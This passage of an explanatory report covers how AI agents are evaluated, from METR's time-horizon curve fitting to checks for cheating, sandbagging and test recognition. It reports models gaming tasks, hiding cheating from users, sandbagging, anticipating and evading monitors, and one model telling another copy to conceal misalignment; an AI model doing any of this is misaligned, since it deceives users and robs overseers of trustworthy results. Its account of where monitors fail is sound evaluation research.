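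The runs should take about a day, but in practice the software that manages them breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR has to restart some runs. Staff then check whether the agent had enough tokens, and use language models, keyword searches and their own reading to find runs in which it may have cheated. Several people review those runs and decide how to score them. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

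METR could save a lot of money by running each task once, but it would learn less about the agent's reliability. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. From a single failure, we can't tell whether GPT-5 never solves a task or solves it four times out of five. Six runs make the difference fairly clear, because if the true success rate is 80%, the chance of six failures in a row is $0.2^6$, or about 1 in 16,000.

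But repeated runs are a poor substitute for more tasks. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed group, and testers draw 20 tasks at random from all three groups. If they run each task once, the standard error of GPT-5's average success rate is about 11 percentage points. Running each task six times reduces the error only to 9.5 points, because the result is the same every time on two-thirds of the tasks. Running 40 tasks once each would reduce it to 7.9 points, with a third as many runs.

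### Fitting the curve

To get from these results to a time horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the agent's chance of completing it:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $b$ is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel out and the chance of success is one half. (METR writes the curve with natural logarithms, which changes the value of $b$ but not the horizon.)

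Take an agent with a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6, values chosen only for illustration. For an 8-hour task, $\log_2 2 - \log_2 8 = -2$, so

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.2}} \approx 0.23.$$

The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
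| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon is the value of $t$ at which the success rate is 0.8. The exponential must then equal one quarter, so $b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and two hours halved 2.31 times is about 24 minutes. An agent that completes half of two-hour tasks can therefore be dependable only on much shorter ones. With a slope of 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be 54 minutes.

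In a real evaluation, METR estimates $h$ and $b$ by having a computer search for the pair of values that makes the agent's successes and failures most probable. Similar tasks count for less, so that one kind of problem does not dominate the result. Each task in a family of $n$ related tasks has a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 16 versions of a problem together count as much as four unrelated tasks.

Because only two numbers describe the whole curve, results on very short tasks can change the estimate for long ones. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been easy for it, and only a shallow curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length, could fit those failures. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two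 hours.

The formula also gives a 99% horizon, about 36 seconds for the illustrative agent, but that figure is unreliable. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. The lack of a reliable 99% horizon is a serious gap for assessing threats that require great reliability, such as rogue replication.

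The formula also assumes that every doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and let METR's data determine the shape of the curve. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

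### How long can the agent work alone?

A two-hour time horizon refers to the time a human expert would need for a task. METR says explicitly that it does not mean the agent can work alone for two hours, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. It might also run for days on a task it never completes if nobody has set a limit on its tokens.

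How long an agent runs before a person checks on it depends on its owner and its scaffold, and neither appears in the formula. But a long horizon makes unsupervised work more worrying, because the agent could accomplish more before anyone checks.

The illustrative agent fails about a third of one-hour tasks, so a two-hour horizon also doesn't guarantee that people can hand over every shorter task.

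### How far to trust the number

METR calculates a confidence interval by *bootstrapping*, which shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks and runs it used. A computer draws a new set of task families at random from the real ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again to get a new horizon. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these horizons. It often runs from about half the estimated horizon to about double it.

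The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was much wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks, the results gave little evidence of the upper limit of its ability.

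A single task could then make a large difference. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour estimate apparently came before METR corrected a mistake in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

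The mistake led METR to test other choices in its analysis, and for Opus 4.6 several of them mattered more than the mistake had:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Making both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

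The adjustment for errors in the human times is very uncertain. METR estimated how the horizon changes when it adds more random error to the times, then extended that relationship backwards to guess what the horizon would be with no error. The direction of the correction is still plausible, because long times in a noisy list are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. Counting failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, would raise the horizons again. Eight hours and twelve hours are both reasonable summaries of the data.

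The trend is more certain than any single horizon, because an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the rate of growth unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Changing the tasks has a larger effect on the trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Anyone comparing two horizons should check that both come from the same version of the suite.

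Which kind of uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Someone planning how often to retest models mainly needs to know the trend. A company deciding whether one model is below a fixed threshold needs to know the level, and the interval may be too wide to tell. For example, METR had judged even a 20-hour time horizon too short for rogue replication, but three months later the interval for Opus 4.6 extended to more than 60 hours.

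### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

A test is *saturated* when the best models do so well that their scores no longer show which is better. On an ordinary benchmark, the scores bunch up near the maximum. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test in which about 6.5% of questions contain errors. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be due to chance.

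A time horizon has no maximum score, so saturation instead makes it hard to estimate. If an agent succeeded in every run, a larger $h$ would always make the results more probable, so no value would be best. A few failures are enough to produce an estimate, but it then depends heavily on them. None of METR's 228 tasks was longer than 30 hours, so any longer time horizon came from extending the curve past the data.

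In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. The following month, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

Also in June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 only 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR based this judgement partly on the trend from earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

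Writing longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $640,000 in wages, even if every attempt succeeded. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

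Longer tasks may also be easier to divide among several workers. Cotra points out that a team can often split a month-long software project into parts and work on them at the same time, whereas several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. If so, agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a large project cleanly is also a long and difficult task. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring how long a task would take a team of people instead of one person.

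METR added longer tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 16-hour notice applied to the older suite, so it doesn't count against these newer figures.

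The update also includes tasks with no simple correct answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. Such tasks are harder to saturate, but they require human judges, who may disagree about what is useful.

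### The assessment of Claude Opus 5.5

METR still had to assess new models after the old suite became saturated and before the November update. On 22 September, it published a summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. These questions are narrower than whether the model could escape control, although rapid automation of research is one of METR's threat models.

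Anthropic gave METR access to the model for ten business days. METR tested it on five tasks, which is far too few to fit a reliable time horizon. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to speed up language model training. Another was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests conceptual reasoning with a collection of rated arguments.

A speed competition has an advantage over a pass-or-fail test because a better agent can usually find a further improvement. It also lets testers compare the costs of agents and people. METR used the NanoGPT competition to try out an "expenditure horizon", the level of spending at which AI agents start to cost more than people for the same result. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that people had achieved speed-ups of about 1% at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. With up to $10,000 of computing,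 GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved 1% to 1.5%. These results are for earlier models, but they suggest that the task can still separate strong models from weaker ones.

Three weeks before the Opus 5.5 summary, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee who follows the company's use of AI in research. METR ran its own tests only to complement that information. A developer can supply far more evidence than an outside team could gather in ten days, but the team then depends on the developer to choose and report it fairly.

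Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5.1, or slightly more so, and "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The company's own measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. The *System Card* adds that external testing was consistent with this. That is weaker than independent confirmation, because METR had not tried to verify whether Opus 5.5 met any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies or whether it was aligned, and because Anthropic could review and edit METR's first draft of its summary before METR approved the final text.

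In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) refers readers to its separate assessment of research at Anthropic, published in November and based on far more internal information. Newsroom America describes that study as heavily redacted and says it found that AI might be speeding up progress at the company by a factor of two. This doesn't necessarily contradict what Anthropic wrote in September, since Anthropic was referring to a "sustained" speedup, the study found only that there might be one, and the two documents cover different periods. But it does show that five tasks can't settle much about a company's rate of progress.

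### Can anyone else get the same result?

Outsiders can check a time horizon by running the agents again or, more cheaply, by redoing the calculation from METR's record of successes and failures. METR publishes its analysis code and data, and Nguyen and Fithian used the data for a reanalysis, as did ErnestScribbler. They could question the shape of the curve and the treatment of human times without paying for any runs, but they could not find out whether the agents would succeed as often if run again.

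To rerun the agents, a researcher needs the tasks and a full record of the settings: the exact model version, the scaffold and its prompts, the token and time limits, the number of runs, and the scoring code. Even a complete record is not enough once a company withdraws the model. When METR introduced its new suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its old chart, partly because some were no longer available.

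Shared software makes the settings easier to record and copy. METR used to run its evaluations on Vivaria, which it built, but has moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI that many other testers use. To check the effect of the move, METR ran five models on its older task suite in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of this was chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them. METR also tried three models in both systems on the enlarged suite, and each model's horizon was almost the same in both.

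Publishing the tasks would make an evaluation much easier to check, but it would also let companies train on them, deliberately or by accident. This training, which testers call contamination, can raise a model's score without making the model better at anything else. METR therefore keeps about 85% of its tasks private and asks others not to train on the rest. When it tests an open model through an outside provider, it also looks for a provider that will not store its data.

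Contamination is hard to diagnose. Leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, as one would expect if Anthropic had trained on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks, which account for nearly all of the difference. Agents also do well on those tasks by improving a program step by step, which Opus 4.6 does especially well in other tests. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that a few tasks can change the result a lot. Testers would need private tasks of the same kind and length as the public ones to distinguish this from contamination.

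Keeping tasks private also prevents readers from seeing whether they have confusing instructions or faulty scoring programs. When METR revised its suite, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because of problems like these. A tester can partly address this by publishing a sample of tasks and the result of every run, as METR does, and by letting an outside reviewer inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer should choose which tasks to inspect, starting with the longest, because a fault in one of those could change the result by hours.

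## Checking whether the model cheated, held back or recognised the test

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring instead of doing the task. It usually makes a model look more capable than it is. *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability, which can make a dangerous model look harmless. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias a result in either direction. A model might behave well because it expects a grader to check its work, or badly because it has worked out that the situation is simulated.

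### Passing a task without doing it

Suppose a tester asks an agent to make a program faster, and a script checks the new program's answers on five inputs. An agent that stored the five correct answers would get an excellent score. The score would be weak evidence of its programming ability, although the trick takes some skill at finding weaknesses in computer systems, which is relevant to loss of control.

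Testers look for reward hacking by checking how the agent got its score. They can read the log of its commands, have another model flag suspicious runs, or build a check into the scoring. ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking challenges, has a built-in check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an agent passes only if it retrieves a secret code created during the run and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended software flaw and not a shortcut.

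Testers can also set a task that nobody can complete honestly, so that any success must be a cheat. In ImpossibleMLEBench, AISI gives models machine learning problems and tells them to aim for impossibly good scores. When AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in mid-2026, the model seemed to anticipate how AISI might monitor it, and sometimes took more sophisticated steps to avoid the checks it expected than GPT-5.5 had. It often played down or omitted the cheating in its messages to the user, while calling it cheating in its written reasoning.

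A person using a chat window would see only the messages. If a chatbot returns a fast program that passes the user's few checks, the user has no more evidence than was available to the script in the example. An experienced programmer could detect the cheating by reading the code, but few people read everything an agent writes in a long session, and many chat products show at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

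### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating made METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol too uncertain to use. OpenAI had given METR access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex agent and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier review of risks at AI companies.

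METR ran the model on its suite of software tasks. METR counted it as cheating when the model improved its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

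METR then estimated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

How testers count cheating can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts a 16-hour task eight times, succeeding honestly twice, failing three times and cheating three times. Its success rate is 25% (2/8) if the cheats count as failures, 40% (2/5) if testers leave them out, and about 63% (5/8) if they count as successes.

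Each way of scoring runs in which the agent cheated assumes how it would have done without cheating. Counting these runs as failures assumes that it could not have solved the task honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well in them as in the other runs. That is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, because most of the excluded runs would then have failed without the cheating.

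If testers catch every cheat, the agent would have solved between 25% and 63% of those eight attempts honestly. The equivalent range for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was too wide to be useful, because the highest of the three estimates was about 24 times the lowest. The two higher estimates were also far beyond the 30-hour length of METR's longest task. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the interval for that estimate stretched to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Even the lowest estimate could be too high if METR missed some cheating. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

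METR still reached a conclusion about the model's capabilities, mainly from benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models in software and research. METR therefore did not believe that the model would make fully automated AI research possible, or that it had reached the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends more on OpenAI's information than a successful measurement would have. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication.

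The evaluation provided more direct evidence about propensity. Across its own runs and the internal incidents that OpenAI reported, METR saw a model that cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI thinks the cheating may partly be a side effect of training the model to be more persistent. METR adds that the wording of a task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. That may help explain why the newer model looked slightly better in AISI's own hacking tests, where AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples and 15% of GPT-5.5's.

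METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. OpenAI had monitored the model's use inside the company, not penalised it for what it wrote in its reasoning, and shared incidents with METR. METR argued that if these practices revealed cheating, they would probably also reveal more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. That holds only if a model would seek power as openly as it cheats. There is reason to doubt this, because in one kind of incident the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

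METR acknowledged this limit, saying it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to evade detection. It thought ordinary testing before release could not settle whether they had, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Looking for deliberate failure

A wrong answer looks the same whether a model can't do a task or is holding back (sandbagging). Someone testing the model by chatting with it would normally assume it lacks the ability. To find out whether it is sandbagging, testers need a comparison, such as the same model's score when it has no reason to fail.

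Apollo Research makes this comparison by changing the incentive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI describe one such test in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The model learns that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. In a control version, a score below the threshold blocks deployment instead. A model that does worse only when a high score has bad consequences is probably sandbagging.

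This kind of test can detect sandbagging in a real model. The released version of OpenAI's o3 sandbagged in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at an earlier stage of training. When Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly, its accuracy did not drop, which is good evidence that this incentive did not make the model sandbag on these questions, though another incentive might. In a different sandbagging assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands a test may do well or badly for reasons unrelated to whether it would sandbag.

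Anthropic used two other checks on Claude Opus 4.6. First, it drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. They came from two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a version without the usual refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or unhelpfulness, and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

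The second check was for scores that fell during training, since a model that began hiding an ability partway through might do worse than its earlier versions. Anthropic compared saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, on about 200 tasks. It flagged a task if the 30th percentile of an earlier version's scores was above the 70th percentile of a later version's, so small drops didn't count.

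Eight tasks met this condition, and Anthropic found innocent explanations for six. Later versions refused three tasks related to weapons of mass destruction, while the version without refusals scored highly on them. Two AI research tasks were nearly saturated and prone to reward hacking. The sixth drop, on a hacking task, was explained by a quirk in how the model handled shorter contexts. Anthropic did not fully understand the other two drops, also on weapons tasks, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation.

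The check can easily miss sandbagging. Suppose a model's true success rate rises from 40% to 70% during training, but it starts holding back and scores only 55%. Its score still rises, so the check finds nothing. A model that held back in every saved version could also pass. Anthropic acknowledged that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging could easily go undetected". It thought current models were unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing down their intentions, but it said unverbalized sandbagging might become a larger concern with more capable models.

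METR also relied on written reasoning when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that METR used a monitor based on o4-mini to review 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. According to METR, the same kind of review caught many cases of cheating, so the monitor could detect at least some misbehaviour.

If the monitor caught every case of sandbagging and found none in 789 independent runs, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of sandbagging. If it caught only half the cases, the bound would be about 0.8%. If the model never wrote down its intention to sandbag, a monitor that depends on the written reasoning would provide no bound.

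### What METR asked OpenAI about GPT-5

METR had not taken rigorous precautions against sandbagging, so it thought a sufficiently capable model could have undermined its tests. It considered this unlikely for GPT-5, because faking the results without getting caught would have required an improbable jump in the model's abilities, in what it had access to, or in its skill at hiding its reasoning. OpenAI was in a much better position to know whether such a jump had happened. METR therefore used its assurance checklist to ask about the assumptions behind its assessment:

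| METR's assumption | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged GPT-5 to hide relevant information or make the results misleading in some other way | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| GPT-5 was unlikely to be far better than existing models at sandbagging or sabotaging research | The measured abilities fitted the trend for the amount of training, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
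| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers had seen | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

These answers address possibilities that more test runs might never reveal. If OpenAI had trained a model to hide an ability, METR could have run it a thousand times and only collected more low scores. But a developer may be mistaken about its own model, so evaluators should not rely on its first answer alone.

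METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a similar list of ten assumptions that METR gave Anthropic. One was that nobody had seen the model sandbag at any point in its training. Another was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning, since such penalties might teach it to conceal its intentions. Anthropic initially answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

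METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers. It had managed only one interview by the time it published the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Testers can measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether it is looking at a test, counting how often it raises the possibility without being asked, or examining its internal activity.

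*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the first method. The team collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each one. A transcript's score was the share of a model's answers that pointed to a test. The team then calculated each model's AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best.

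An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUROC among its nine models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. Li and colleagues changed both the transcripts and the questions, so the results are not directly comparable. They found that using the same questions for every model could underestimate the AUROC by as much as 0.08. Among real-use transcripts, differences in which model wrote them accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, so such a benchmark may partly measure how models react to a writing style.

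A model that can recognise a test when someone asks may not think about the possibility otherwise. How often models raise it unprompted varies enormously:

| Model and setting | How often it came up |
|---|---|
| o3 in alignment tests, during one stage of training | Rose from 2% to 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, during training | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| An early version of GPT-5.5, in Apollo's tests | 43% |
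| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Apollo's tests | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in two AISI tests of research sabotage | 3.2% and 9% |
| ChatGPT replies in real use, counting any reasoning about grading or oversight | About 0.03% |

The figures for o3 and ChatGPT come from Schoen and Nitishinskaya, and those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's system card. The Claude figures come from Anthropic, as cited by Li and colleagues.

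Most of these rates cannot be compared, because the testers used different situations and definitions. *Value Leakage* (2026), for instance, uses a seven-point scale on which remarks about a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario" count as awareness. The kind of task also affects the rate. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which examines how models respond to hints about preferences, 11 of the 15 models mentioned testing less than 5% of the time in every condition. A story in which an AI system finds a chance to sabotage its makers probably seems more like a test than these hints do.

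Even where two rates are comparable, a lower one is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer of Apollo's tests than GPT-5.5 did, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned fewer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by looking inside models for patterns that distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. It reports such a pattern in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the pattern might reflect differences in wording, and it does not show that a model acts on the distinction.

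Chatbot users usually have none of these measurements. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it would copy itself to another server if nobody were watching. The question looks very much like a test, and if the answer is reassuring, the user will not know whether the chatbot recognised it as a test.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Anthropic investigated this by suppressing internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers subtracted one recording from the other to get a direction associated with testing, then weakened that direction while the model worked. As a control, they did the same with directions from unrelated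 pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

When researchers weakened the direction from the testing pair during automated audits, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by cooperating with misuse and harmful instructions in its system prompt. The control directions had much smaller effects. In separate scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero even when mentions of testing fell substantially.

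The audits suggest that normal testing may make Opus 4.6 look somewhat more resistant to misuse than it is. Anthropic also offers a more benign explanation, that the model may consider whether a request is a test as part of recognising misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. The scenarios with near-zero rates are encouraging, but the model may have recognised them as tests in a way the researchers did not suppress.

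Comparing runs where a model mentions testing with runs where it doesn't provides weaker evidence. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 showed less evaluation awareness in runs where it took covert action, and OpenAI's system card treated this as some evidence that the model changed its behaviour when it was being tested. Apollo withdrew that interpretation in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, saying it no longer considered the correlation clear evidence. An obviously artificial scenario might both prompt more remarks about testing and offer less temptation to deceive, which would produce the same correlation. Apollo also reported lower rates of covert action, 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3, after adopting a stricter definition in one scenario.

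OpenAI's researchers could not fully explain a change in o3 either. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between a late stage of reinforcement learning and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model might have learned either to behave well for the right reasons or to stop writing about the grader.

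This uncertainty can prevent testers from reaching any conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the results were unreliable.

### Are structured evaluations any better than impressions?

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* connects the model's cheating with how rarely it said it recognised a test. The article warns that a finding of no catastrophic misalignment may soon be "indistinguishable from a model being a really good liar". A sceptic could go further and argue that if the same runs can give a time horizon of 11 hours or 270, and a model can hide what it knows, a formal score may be no better than a user's impression and merely look more scientific.

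The sceptic's argument is weakest for cheating. A chat user who received GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating solutions might well have counted them as successes. METR had the logs, several runs of each task and the model's reasoning, so it could find cheats and warn people not to rely on the result. It could also recalculate the result under different assumptions, which is not possible with a chat user's impression.

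There is also evidence that written reasoning can expose some kinds of misbehaviour. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it was using one.

However, a model may learn to recognise tests without ever reasoning about them in writing. METR raised this objection about Claude Opus 4 in response to Anthropic's 2025 risk report. Written reasoning can also become harder to interpret. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading or monitoring it, and OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this.

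Models may also get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to alter its reasoning in specified ways, such as by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, it succeeded in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Success is still rare. AISI found that monitors remained effective when given GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, but were much less reliable when given only its actions. Without readable reasoning, testers would therefore lose much of their advantage in detecting sandbagging, though they could still compare scores under different incentives or train the model further.

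Ordinary use provides some evidence that tests cannot, because a model doing real work has no test to recognise. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, and said it was more confident in its conclusions because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. OpenAI uses real conversations in its testing by having a new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations with an older one. It found very little reasoning about grading or oversight in these simulations. But such conversations cover only situations users have already created, and few users give a model a realistic opportunity to escape control.

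## Judging whether test results hold outside the test

Even a score unaffected by cheating or sandbagging comes from particular tasks in a particular setting. An agent that can't copy itself in an isolated environment might manage it on the open internet, and a model that sabotages a fictional company might behave well in a real one. *Validity* refers to how well a result supports the conclusion drawn from it. It depends on the conclusion as well as the test, so the same score can be good evidence for a modest claim but poor evidence for a sweeping one.

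*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it was designed to measure. Suppose testers want to know whether a model tries to preserve itself, so they write a scenario in which the model can avoid shutdown and finish its assigned work only by using blackmail. A model that chooses blackmail may be trying to preserve itself, or it may only be trying to finish the work.

*Content validity* is the degree to which a test covers all the important parts of the property it is meant to measure. A replication test has poor content validity if agents have to install a model on a new machine but never have to pay for the machine or hide from its owner.

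*External validity* is how far a result holds outside the conditions of the test. When AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, it warned that its results could not rule out sabotage in real conditions, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised them as tests.

Successes have the same limitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that testers can predict how a model will do on similar tasks from the same set, but that it is unclear how much of an ability will carry over to a different context.

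### Grading the evidence on loss of control

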